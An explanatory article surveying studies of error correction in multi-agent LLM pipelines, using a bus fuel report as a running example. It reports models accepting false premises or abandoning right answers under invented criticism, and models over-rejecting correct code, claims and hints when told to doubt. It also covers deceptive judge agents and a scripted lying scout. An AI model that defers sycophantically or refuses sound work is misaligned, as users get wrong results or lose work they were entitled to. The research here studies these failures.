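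The strongest effects came from wording that discouraged checking. GPT-5.1's acceptance rose from 18.3% to 61.0% when the user said there was "no need to verify the basics", and to 90.0% when the user asked for facts without caveats. The sample prompts also change other details, such as the user's claimed expertise, so the wording may not account for the whole rise. With the most extreme wording, an instruction to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise, acceptance dropped to 38.0%. It also dropped in the other three models tested, probably because such wording resembles the attacks that models learn to refuse.

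None of these tests involved a team of agents, but a typical brief from an orchestrator has most of the features that made models less likely to correct errors. It assigns a role, fixes a format and length, and asks for the result with no commentary, often because a program has to read the answer. A developer who adds "return only the table" to the analyst's instructions to keep the output tidy may also leave the analyst nowhere to mention a problem.

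The experiment covers only claims that a model can judge from its training, so its results don't apply to the council's fuel figures, which no model could correct from memory under either kind of request.

### Does the model register the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model detects the false claim but fails to act on it. To test this, they examined the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B as it processed 134 false premises that it had corrected in the bare request and accepted in a work request. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at one of the model's layers. The hidden states for the words of the false claim were almost identical in both settings, with a similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The model also rated the words about equally improbable in both settings (a correlation of 0.96).

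The close match between the hidden states in the two settings is weaker evidence than it looks. The model processes text from left to right, so nothing that follows a claim can affect the hidden states for that claim. In the published examples, the format and the instruction to keep to the task cause most of the suppression, and both come after the claim. The background comes before the claim but had almost no effect on behaviour. A close match was therefore nearly guaranteed. There is also no comparison with true claims, whose hidden states would presumably match just as closely. The match shows that the model processes the claim in the same way in both settings, but not that it recognises the claim as false.

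The hidden states for the two settings separated later, in the middle layers at the last token of the request, just before the model starts to answer. In the early layers, attention to the false claim was only about 0.6 times as strong when the claim was part of a work request. In later layers it was more than twice as strong, apparently too late to change the answer. This fits the idea that the request's framing determines what kind of answer the model gives, though finding this attention pattern doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour.

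An experiment that changes a model's internal state is more convincing. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English. They took 25 cases in which the model had given a false answer from the prompt while the true one was still detectable in its hidden states. When they removed the component of the hidden states that corresponded to the false word, the model gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. It gave the correct answer in none of them when they removed a random component or the one for an unrelated word. At least in those 11 cases, the model had the right answer available and the false one was blocking it.

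### Two ways to restore corrections

Chen and colleagues tried two interventions on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both change the model's hidden states as it generates text, without retraining.

Correction direction steering uses 30 separate pairs of requests, each with the same false claim in a bare version and a work version. At a chosen layer, the experimenters average the difference between the two hidden states:

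d = average of [h(bare request) − h(work request)]

They scale *d* to length 1 and add it to the hidden state at each step of writing, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α × d / |d|

The result pushes the model toward the state it is in when it corrects people. Dynamic payload amplification, which needs no such pairs, finds the stretch of text that gains the most attention between the early and late layers. This is usually the false claim. The method then adds the average hidden state of that stretch at the final layer.

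| | Qwen3.5-9B: claims corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: MMLU-Pro score | Llama 3.1 8B: claims corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 77.6% | 39.6% |
| Instruction to flag factual errors | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% |
| Correction direction steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Dynamic payload amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% |

Qwen starts at 0% because the 134 test cases are the ones it had failed. Qwen's scores also count answers that express doubt but then carry on with the false claim, while Llama's count only full corrections.

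On Qwen, steering had more than twice the effect of every other method except payload amplification and one existing decoding method, but Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by nearly 17 points. The nine-point gain from payload amplification is somewhat uncertain because the test used only 233 questions and left out answers that exceeded the length limit. Steering and payload amplification both require access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model through an online service don't have.

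Chen and colleagues did not test either method on requests with true premises. A model pushed toward correcting people may also start to dispute true statements, and they would not have detected this. Steering lowered the MMLU-Pro score, so it has side effects, but the drop does not show whether false corrections are among them.

### A wrong first answer in a three-agent pipeline

When one agent makes an early decision for the others, they start from any mistake it makes. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often later agents repair such a mistake in a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. The planner answers a multiple-choice question rather than writing a plan. The executor sees that answer and gives its own, and the critic sees both and gives the final answer.

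Barrak ran eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three sets. The planner's error rate varied widely with the model and the type of question.

| Planner | PythonIO (reasoning about code) | LogiQA (formal logic) | AGIEval (school and university exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79% | 15.19% | 7.35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.94% | 22.03% | 13.43% |
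| GPT-4o | 11.02% | 28.62% | 40.49% |

According to Barrak, the vast majority of failures that no later agent repaired began with the planner. The paper gives no percentage, but its accuracy and harm figures imply roughly nine in ten.

The rule for assigning blame makes this result much less informative, because it attributes the error to the planner whenever all three agents answer wrongly. That is correct if the executor copied the planner's wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. But a question that is too hard for all three agents produces the same record, and in some arrangements the three agents are the same model. Barrak would have needed to run the executor on the same questions without the planner's answer to separate the two explanations.

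Later agents corrected many wrong first answers. GPT-4o was the planner in two arrangements, and its first answer on AGIEval was wrong 213 times. Those arrangements ended with only about 84 wrong answers, so the later agents must have corrected at least 129 of the errors, or about 60%. They could do this because they still had the original material, unlike the analyst in the bus report.

Barrak also measured how often critics made answers worse. As a critic, GPT-4o turned a wrong answer into a right one in 5.20% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 0.89%. Claude did so in 3.04% and 1.90% of cases, a much smaller net gain. These appear to be percentages of all the answers an agent saw, not just the wrong ones. An agent placed after a weak planner therefore had more errors to fix, so we can't tell from these figures which model is the better critic.

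Barrak attributes large gains in accuracy to structured handoffs, which use a fixed format and record each agent's answer. Three copies of Claude scored 61.42% on PythonIO in a simple pipeline and 97.64% with structured handoffs. But Claude's first answers in the structured pipelines were already right about 96% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered the same questions alone. Almost all of the gain therefore came before the first handoff. A change in the prompt, or in how the program read the answers, seems a more likely cause than better checking between agents.

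### Hazards in raw data

Chen and Arifuzzaman built DiscRun-Bench to measure whether agents report hidden problems in data. It has 33 tasks based on ten groups of real data, including river flows, inflation and loan records. Each group contains hazards, which are features that can make a sensible-looking analysis wrong, such as unconverted units, undeclared gaps in coverage, or a list of companies that leaves out those that failed. One version of each task doesn't mention the hazards, and most of the others name one.

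The test scores whether the data is correct separately from whether the agent mentioned the hazards, and the agent must succeed at both to pass. An agent can get the numbers right without telling the next user that a third of the records were missing.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed a needed unit conversion in only one of 38 cases, but they missed 36 of 37 cases in which the documentation described a different format from the one in the file. In the bus report, a researcher that reads the heading "US gallons" would therefore probably convert the figures. The analyst receives a column already labelled "litres", so it can't see that the figures were originally in gallons.

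Chen and Arifuzzaman placed Haiku in a four-stage loop called Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve to find out whether agents could do better with the same abilities. In the Plan stage, the model reads the request and sets out the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. In the Run stage, the ordinary agent works with this plan added to its instructions, but may depart from it if the data contradict it. In the Verify stage, a model reviews the submitted answer and a program checks the format of the files. The Resolve stage either sends the work back with corrections or asks for a person's help.

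Haiku's rate of reporting hazards rose from 0.738 to 0.898, slightly above the 0.852 that the larger Sonnet model reached without the loop. The average task score, which also reflects correctness, rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman traced the gain in score to four sources:

| Source | Share of the gain in task score |
|---|---|
| Planning before the run | 57% |
| More tolerant reading of submitted answers | 48% |
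| Retry after the model's own review | 6% |
| Tasks that got worse | −10% |

The tolerant reading corrects for a formatting problem unrelated to hazards. In 15% of its runs without the loop, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the original program rejected it. Chen and Arifuzzaman could rescore only about 30% of these failures, so the 48% is an estimate, and they put the possible range at 14% to 71%. They could not recalculate the hazard-reporting rate this way, so formatting may also explain some of its rise.

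The retry contributes little because the reviewing model reads the answer and the result of a format check but doesn't go back to the data. If the answer rests on a wrong assumption about the file, the reviewer gets no new information that could reveal it. In some of the tasks that got worse, the plan included the right constraint, but the agent ignored it and the reviewer didn't catch the mistake.

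The loop also did not help two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini. Flash-Lite stopped after two rounds when run without the loop and acted aimlessly when run with it. GPT-4o mini filled its context before it could submit a clean answer.

DiscRun-Bench doesn't count false warnings. Its program only searches for keywords about the real hazards in each data set. An agent that listed every common data problem in every report would score very well, but its readers would soon stop reading the warnings. The rise to 0.898 therefore shows that Haiku mentioned more of the real hazards, but not that its warnings became more trustworthy.

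### A particular question or a general warning

With a specific check on its input, such as "What unit does the source page give for the fuel column?", the analyst knows where to look and when to stop. If the page gives litres, the analyst has its answer and carries on. A general instruction such as "Check the figures carefully" has no clear end point, so an agent can satisfy it by finding nothing or by objecting to something harmless.

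The evidence favours asking about a specific claim over telling a model to look for errors in general, although no study here compares the two directly. When Chen and colleagues told models to flag factual errors before starting work, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 20.5% of the claims it had previously accepted, and Llama did no better than before. In Davide and Collovà's tests, Minerva repeated 18 of 25 falsehoods when the prompt took them for granted and asked about something else, but only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. Asking about the claim directly led the model to use knowledge it already had.

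Naming a hazard also helped with raw data. Sonnet passed 70% of the DiscRun-Bench tasks that named one, well above its rate on the matching tasks that didn't. Such hints helped even when Sonnet had already noticed the problem. Without a hint, it spent 19 rounds trying to work out which entries in a set of loan records referred to the same borrower, and earned only partial credit. With a hint, it passed one version of the task in 11 rounds and another in 16.

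However, a developer can prepare questions only about known problems, such as those with units, dates, duplicates and missing records. Nobody may have thought to ask, for example, whether the council's figures leave out buses on loan from another city.

Planning may partly fill that gap. The planning stage had no list of hazards for each task, yet Haiku's rate of reporting hazards that the prompt hadn't named rose from 0.571 to 0.739. The planning and review prompts shared some vocabulary with a few of the tasks, but most of the overall gain remained when those tasks were excluded. A plan that commits the agent to particular files and outputs gives it something to compare with the data, which is more concrete than a general instruction to doubt but less reliable than a question about the right column.

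### Warnings that readers miss

A model that notices a false assumption may still fail to correct it clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond when users make a false statement while asking for something else, such as search terms for an exam topic. The models pushed back in 65.3% of these responses. But 29.4% of all responses mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and the agreement usually came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its responses.

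The objections were also easy to overlook. A typical response was about 47 lines long, and the objection took up only two or three of them. Often the model called the statement an oversimplification or a matter of debate rather than false. Models also objected less to a statement that the user attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. That is sensible in general, but unhelpful when a false figure is attributed to a respectable source.

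In one experiment, 300 people each rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's response to each. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably shifted ratings toward "inaccurate". After explicit refutation, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect, so the best wording may depend on the audience.

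The readers in this experiment were people, but there is some reason to doubt that a downstream agent would be better at finding two lines among 47. In 19 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, an agent acknowledged evidence against an error and carried on anyway. Text also tends to get shorter at handoffs, and a polite reservation is easy to cut. If the researcher writes that the fuel data are "very useful, though some sources may report volumes differently", the analyst will probably receive only a column of numbers. "The source is in US gallons; these figures are not yet converted" would be harder to lose, especially in a separate field that the next agent has to read.

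The researchers also tried starting each response with "Wait a minute". This made models object to false statements more often, in some cases as often as when a user asked directly whether the statement was true. But some of the extra objections were to true statements, which the test also included.

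## What happens when a model is told to doubt its inputs

Developers who add a line such as "upstream data may be wrong, so don't take it on trust" to an agent's instructions may likewise find that the agent objects to correct inputs. Some say that non-reasoning models overreact to such a line and become "paranoid", while reasoning models weigh the input sensibly. In the bus report, a paranoid analyst might send back a correct table, report a column missing when it is there, or refuse to estimate any saving because it can't verify the data. Researchers call it over-correction when a model rejects or changes correct inputs because of excessive doubt.

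There is good evidence that models find more faults in sound work when a prompt asks them to look for faults. There is less evidence that reasoning models behave differently, and most of it is about a related but separate question, whether a model abandons its own correct answer when a critic challenges it.

### How many false alarms a chain can afford

Suppose a step goes wrong with probability *e*. A check then repairs a share *d* of the wrong steps and spoils a share *f* of the correct ones. The step ends up right if it was right and the check left it alone, or if it was wrong and the check repaired it:

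accuracy after the check = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ed

Accuracy without the check is 1 − e, so the check helps only if it repairs more steps than it spoils. That requires ed > (1 − e)f, or

f < ed / (1 − e)

In a hypothetical case where 5% of steps go wrong and the check repairs 80% of them, the limit is 0.04/0.95, or about 4.2%.

| Correct steps spoiled by the check | Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps |
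|---|---|---|
| No check | 95.0% | 60% |
| 0% | 99.0% | 90% |
| 1% | about 98.1% | 82% |
| 4.2% | 95.0% | 60% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 33% |

The limit is low because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Even a check that repaired every error would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than 5.3% of the correct steps. The limit also falls as models improve. At the same 80% repair rate, the check breaks even when it spoils 20% of correct steps for a model that errs on 20% of steps, but only 0.8% for a model that errs on 1%. Telling a model to doubt its inputs may therefore hurt a more accurate model even if it helped its predecessor.

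*f* counts the correct steps that end up wrong, not all the correct steps that the check flags. If the reviewer wrongly questions the fuel table and the researcher reopens the page, confirms the figures and carries on, the false alarm has only delayed the work. Most experiments measure how often a model objects to correct work, but the damage depends on what the other agents do next.

### The same instruction on sound and faulty questions

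*It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), a short tutorial for people who use AI at work, warns that one model also objected to 57% of sound questions when asked to look for false premises. The figure comes from Wagner's experiment in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). That experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of the developers' claim.

The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators had already marked which ones rested on a false assumption. Wagner gave 120 questions with a false assumption and 120 without one to Llama-3.1-8B, first with a plain request for an answer, then with an added instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Wagner then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. Both are small non-reasoning models.

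| When the model received the added instruction | Llama: false premises contested | Llama: sound questions contested | Qwen: false premises contested | Qwen: sound questions contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| On the 35% that a probe picked out | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

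The instruction made the models object to false premises, but it didn't help Qwen tell good questions from bad ones, and it helped Llama very little. For example, Llama objected to a sound question by claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Wagner concludes that the instruction changes how readily a model objects but not its knowledge. A separate test supports this: when asked directly whether a question's premise was sound, the two models scored about 0.65 at telling sound premises from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

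The test makes the instruction look better than it should because half the questions had false premises, compared with only about a quarter in the original collection. With the original mix, about 70% of Llama's objections would be to sound questions. If only 5% of questions were faulty, as in the arithmetic above, about 94% would be. Many of the justified objections also gave the wrong reason. An automatic comparison with the annotators' corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises, though it probably missed some correct ones that were worded differently.

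The last row of the table comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states and estimates whether the question is sound. The model received the instruction only when the probe gave a low estimate. The share of Llama's objections aimed at a premise that was actually false then rose from 56% to 75%, a clear gain but smaller than the threefold improvement in precision that Wagner reports. This suggests that the models hold some information about bad premises that they don't use when answering. However, like the steering methods, the probe needs access to the model's internals, and the experiment didn't cover larger models or reasoning models.

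### Invented defects in correct code

Code is useful for testing false alarms because a test suite can establish which programs are correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected over 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution, and asked five models whether each solution met the written requirement. The models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The results below are for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks.

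| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: shortest prompt | Buggy code accepted: longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
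| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

With the longest prompt, every model rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones than with the shortest. GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs but caught only four more buggy ones. If every rejected correct program ended up broken and every rejected buggy one ended up fixed, GPT-4o's review with the shortest prompt would fix more programs than it broke only where more than 21% of the submitted programs had bugs. With the longest prompt, the figure would be 42%. Those assumptions are harsh, since a correct program may still work after being rewritten.

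The prompts included no instruction to be suspicious. They also required the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led GPT-4o to reject. The request for an explanation and a fix must have changed the verdict itself, perhaps because "no" leads to a longer answer that looks more helpful. A developer could therefore make a reviewer more suspicious by accident when adding a field for suggested corrections.

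The word "paranoid" fits the explanations for rejecting correct code fairly well. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of them by their main complaint. In 48.2%, it was a supposed flaw in the logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% on a supposed mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

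*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) also attributes the failures to requiring the model to propose a fix, and it offers two prompts that drop this requirement. With one prompt, the model lists everything the code has to do and then checks each item. With the other, it summarizes the requirement and the program's behaviour separately before comparing them. Both replace an open-ended search for faults with questions the model can finish answering, much like asking the analyst what unit the source page gives.

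Language models also seem prone to negative judgments in general. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, tested pairs of statements that made opposite claims about the same information. When judging the statements against a given text, models leaned toward calling them false, and they were more overconfident when they answered "false". An instruction to doubt may therefore strengthen a tendency the model already has.

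### Scepticism that no one asked for

Some models are over-sceptical and reject valid claims as well as invalid ones. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) uses 454 short scenarios, each with a claim about cause and effect, and scores models separately on accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones. At the simplest level, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 10% each, and GPT-4-Turbo none. All five rejected at least 96% of the invalid claims.

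In one scenario, someone strikes a match, friction creates heat, and the sulphur ignites. Haiku denied that the strike caused the match to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary, which is a standard almost no everyday claim could meet.

Haiku's 60% is evidence of over-correction, but not of the effect of telling a model to doubt, because the prompt was a plain yes-or-no question. It also isn't evidence of a difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 are non-reasoning models too and didn't show the same problem. Chang suspects that safety training is the cause but acknowledges that behavioural tests can't confirm this. With 50 valid claims per model, Haiku's true rate could be from about 45% to 74%.

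Another test in the same study comes closer to an instruction to doubt. After each model judged a claim valid or flawed, the experimenters told it they suspected its answer was inaccurate and asked it to think again, whether or not the answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy before the challenge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
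| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 64.9% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 100% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 5.4% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 100% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

Putting the two middle columns, *d* and *f*, into the formula gives the last column almost exactly. GPT-5.2 corrected wrong answers at about five times the rate it abandoned right ones, but it lost accuracy because it had far more right answers to lose. It abandoned 12.7% of its right answers, above its limit of 9.0%. GPT-3.5 gained accuracy because it started with so many wrong answers. The correction rates deserve some caution, since Sonnet's 100% is based on only about ten wrong answers. Also, with only two possible verdicts, a model that changes a wrong one always ends up with the right one, whether or not it has reconsidered anything.

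Chang also warns that too sceptical a tone "can induce paranoid over-refusal", while too weak a tone leaves a model open to sycophancy. This is almost word for word the developers' claim, but the study doesn't measure it. It uses one neutral instruction and one sceptical one, and it always combines the sceptical one with other changes. Chang leaves separating their effects to future work.

### An audit for consistency, tested with good and bad hints

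Those other changes are part of Recursive Causal Audit, a method Chang designed to keep a model from giving in to pressure without making it reject everything.

1. The model gives a verdict with a short justification, under a neutral instruction to be helpful and rigorous.
2. A judge model with no answer key checks that the answer has the required parts, that these don't contradict one another, and that the verdict follows from the reasoning. If the user has suggested an answer, the judge also checks that the model hasn't adopted it merely on the user's word.
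3. If the answer fails, the judge's criticism goes into the next prompt. The model now receives an instruction to be "highly skeptical" and ignore all hints, and must list the variables, the supposed causes and its assumptions.
4. After a third failure, the model must also state what missing information would change its verdict and what has to hold if the claim is true.
5. After five attempts, the program returns the one that drew the mildest criticism.

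The model is therefore told to doubt an answer only after that answer has failed a check, and it is also told what specifically was wrong. This is a more careful use of doubt than always telling the model to distrust everything.

To test whether the audit also made a model reject good advice, Chang gave GPT-5.1 each of 500 school mathematics problems twice, once with a wrong hint and once with a correct one.

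| Method | Wrong hints followed | Correct hints accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed step-by-step working | 11.4% | 100% | 84.2% |
| Majority of five attempts | 8.2% | 100% | 86.1% |
| Reflexion (retrying after written self-feedback) | 7.8% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Self-Refine (criticising and revising its own answer) | 9.1% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Recursive Causal Audit | 0% | 88% | 90.5% |

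Rejecting 12% of correct hints did little harm beyond using extra tokens, because GPT-5.1 then solved the school mathematics problems itself. The same rate would matter more in a pipeline. If an agent received 1,000 inputs and 5% of them were wrong, the audit would stop about four more bad inputs than Reflexion, but it would also reject 114 good ones. The agent might have no way to replace them. The analyst in the bus report, for example, can't work out the council's fuel consumption by reasoning alone.

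A stricter judge might make that problem worse. Chang describes a "paranoia tax", in which the judge rejects answers that are valid but brief. On 100 harder problems, GPT-5.1 scored 79% when it judged itself and 87% when the much weaker GPT-3.5 judged it, as would be expected if GPT-5.1 was too strict. But with only 100 problems, the gap could easily be due to chance, and it nearly disappeared on the larger set (95.6% against 96.0%).

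The judge checks only for consistency, so an analyst that mistook gallons for litres but then calculated correctly would pass at step 2 and never receive the sceptical instruction.

### Reasoning models under false criticism

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. One agent, the generator, answers a question, another, the judge, criticises the answer, and the generator may then revise it. One version of the judge criticises every answer, and another criticises only correct ones. Depending on the test, the judge uses a stock phrase of disapproval, invents studies and statistics, or quotes real web pages.

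The table gives results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, for the judge that cited invented studies. Ming and colleagues publish the accuracies and correction rates. The share of right answers abandoned is calculated from the runs in which the judge attacked only right answers. The last column uses the formula above to give the abandonment rate at which criticism would have left accuracy unchanged.

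| Model | Accuracy before criticism | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after criticism of every answer | Break-even abandonment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.0% | 31% | 49% | 66.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.3% | 30% | 39% | 68.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 45% | 58% | 54.6% | 2.1% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 97.2% | 5% | 33% | 92.9% | 1.0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 97.6% | 3% | 34% | 95.4% | 0.8% |

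The two reasoning models abandoned their right answers far less often, although even they lost more right answers than they gained. They also seem to have been more selective about which answers they abandoned. On WinoGrande, a set of two-option language questions, GPT-4o abandoned about 63% of its right answers and 66% of its wrong ones, so being right made little difference to whether it kept an answer. o4-mini abandoned about 7% of its right answers and 44% of its wrong ones. When the judge switched from a scholarly tone to leading questions, o4-mini abandoned more of its right answers, about 21%.

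Over four rounds of criticism, the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 rose and fell repeatedly. A common pattern was right, wrong, right, wrong, right, as the model changed its answer each time the judge objected. Whether such a run ends on the correct answer depends on whether the developer allows an even or odd number of rounds. o4-mini's answers were much more stable.

Two details weaken the case for a divide between reasoning and non-reasoning models. First, each model served as its own judge in the main tests, so each faced criticism it had written itself. The quality of the criticism matters, because Qwen2.5's accuracy after criticism was 68.0% with itself as judge but 60.4% with GPT-4.1 as judge. Second, when every model received the same stock phrases, GPT-4o fell from 96.5% to 76.0% on the science questions, but Qwen2.5, also a non-reasoning model, lost only about six points, close to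 o4-mini's drop from 98% to 93%.

The experiment measures too much trust in the input rather than paranoia, although both can lose correct work. Ming and colleagues told every generator to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted. In almost half the cases where GPT-4o's own answer was right, it still accepted the feedback of a judge that was inventing evidence. The experiment had no run without the instruction, so the results don't show whether it helped.

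Real evidence swayed the models more than invented evidence did. When the judge quoted web pages in support of another answer, most of the models, including o3-mini, lost more than half their accuracy, while o4-mini lost less. Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. For example, one question asks which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The expected answer is plastic bottles, but the judge could point out that smelters use a petroleum product to make aluminium for cans. How an agent should choose between conflicting sources is a separate problem.

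Newer reasoning models show a similar partial advantage. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine of them under pressure over several turns. Most did significantly better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and conformity together accounted for half of the failures.

Ordinary models followed wrong hints more often on Chang's mathematics problems when asked to write out their working, so this prompting doesn't have the same effect as training a model to reason. GPT-3.5 followed 68% of the wrong hints when it answered directly and 87% when it reasoned step by step first. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 54.5%. The extra text apparently let these models justify the hint.

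### GPT-5.2's non-committal answers

Chang's finding that GPT-5.2 rarely committed to an answer seems to count against the divide. On 100 counterfactual claims, it answered "conditional" 92% of the time, meaning that the scenario didn't settle the matter. It also correctly rejected only 20% of invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4-Turbo. If GPT-5.2 was reasoning at length, it would be an example of a capable reasoning model that doesn't commit to answers.

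GPT-5.2 can run with or without extended reasoning. The paper specifies a temperature of zero (a setting that minimizes randomness) but no reasoning setting, so the result isn't evidence for or against a difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

The 92% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The confidence intervals for the 92% and the 20% each fit a sample of 100 answers, but 92 "conditional" answers and 20 rejections can't come from the same 100. The two figures may come from different prompts, since the study also used a prompt that allowed only "valid" or "invalid". If the 20% comes from that prompt, hedging can't explain it, because the model had no option to hedge. Elsewhere, the paper's error breakdown classifies only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excessive hedging and 59.5% as correct.

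The scoring of individual cases raises further doubt. In one example, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The answer scored as correct for whether the light would have stayed off without her is "conditional". In another, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps. GPT-5.2 answers "conditional" for essentially the same reason, but Chang treats this as a failure. At least some of the responses counted as paralysis therefore gave an answer that is scored as correct elsewhere in the benchmark.

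### The comparison that is still missing

A proper test of the developers' claim would vary whether the input is sound, whether the instructions are neutral or sceptical, and whether the same model reasons at length or answers directly. Wagner varied the input and the instructions, but only with small non-reasoning models. Jin and Chen varied the input and the prompt, but asked for explanations and fixes rather than for doubt. Ming and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models under one fixed instruction. None tested agents handing work to one another in a pipeline.

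Studies have measured models finding faults in sound work when prompted to look for them, and the effect is large for some models. The narrower claim that non-reasoning models become paranoid when told to doubt, while reasoning models don't, still rests on practitioners' experience. It is plausible, since reasoning models were more selective under criticism, but some evidence points the other way. In AgentProcessBench, the test of step-by-step judging, extra scrutiny led some models to invent rules and mark correct steps as wrong. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* cites a result from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of 20 models, in which reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining questions they couldn't answer. A model that rarely declines will look less paranoid than other models even if its judgment is no better.

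The model's ability to check its inputs probably matters at least as much as how it reasons. A reasoning analyst told to doubt the bus figures can redo every sum, which should reduce false alarms about arithmetic. But if it objects to the unit without seeing the source page, it is guessing, and it would raise the same objection to a table that really was in litres.

Developers can measure their own sceptical agent's false-alarm rate by running it on inputs they know to be correct. If it raises no false alarms in *n* independent cases, the true rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under the 4.2% limit from the earlier example therefore takes about 70 correct inputs with no false alarms, and showing that it is under 1% takes about 300.

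## Deciding which agent to believe

An agent that reads one other agent's work can accept, check or reject it. In a larger team, several agents may disagree, and the agent reading their work has to decide which to believe. If two researchers collect fuel figures for the bus report and one labels the column "litres" while the other labels it "gallons", a general instruction to be sceptical doesn't help the analyst decide which table to use.

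### One lying scout among four

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests whether a model can work out which of its sources to ignore. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two roads to take, that depend on conditions it can't observe. Four scouts give partial, overlapping reports on those conditions, such as the speed of traffic on certain roads. Three scouts are scripted to be honest, and the fourth is scripted to lie at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. The listener gets no warning that any scout may be unreliable, but because the reports overlap, the liar will sooner or later contradict an honest scout.

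Two policies serve as baselines. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, including contradictory ones. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. Suppose traffic moves at 50 km/h on the first road and 45 km/h on the second, and the liar reports 20 for the first road while two honest scouts report 50. The average is 40, so a listener that trusts everyone picks the second road, which is slower. If the listener has learned to drop the liar's reports, it uses 50 and picks the first road. The second policy can still go wrong early in a run, before two scouts have contradicted the liar.

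Anthropic compares models by how much of the gap between the two policies they close:

share of gap closed = (model − trust everyone) / (learn who lies − trust everyone)

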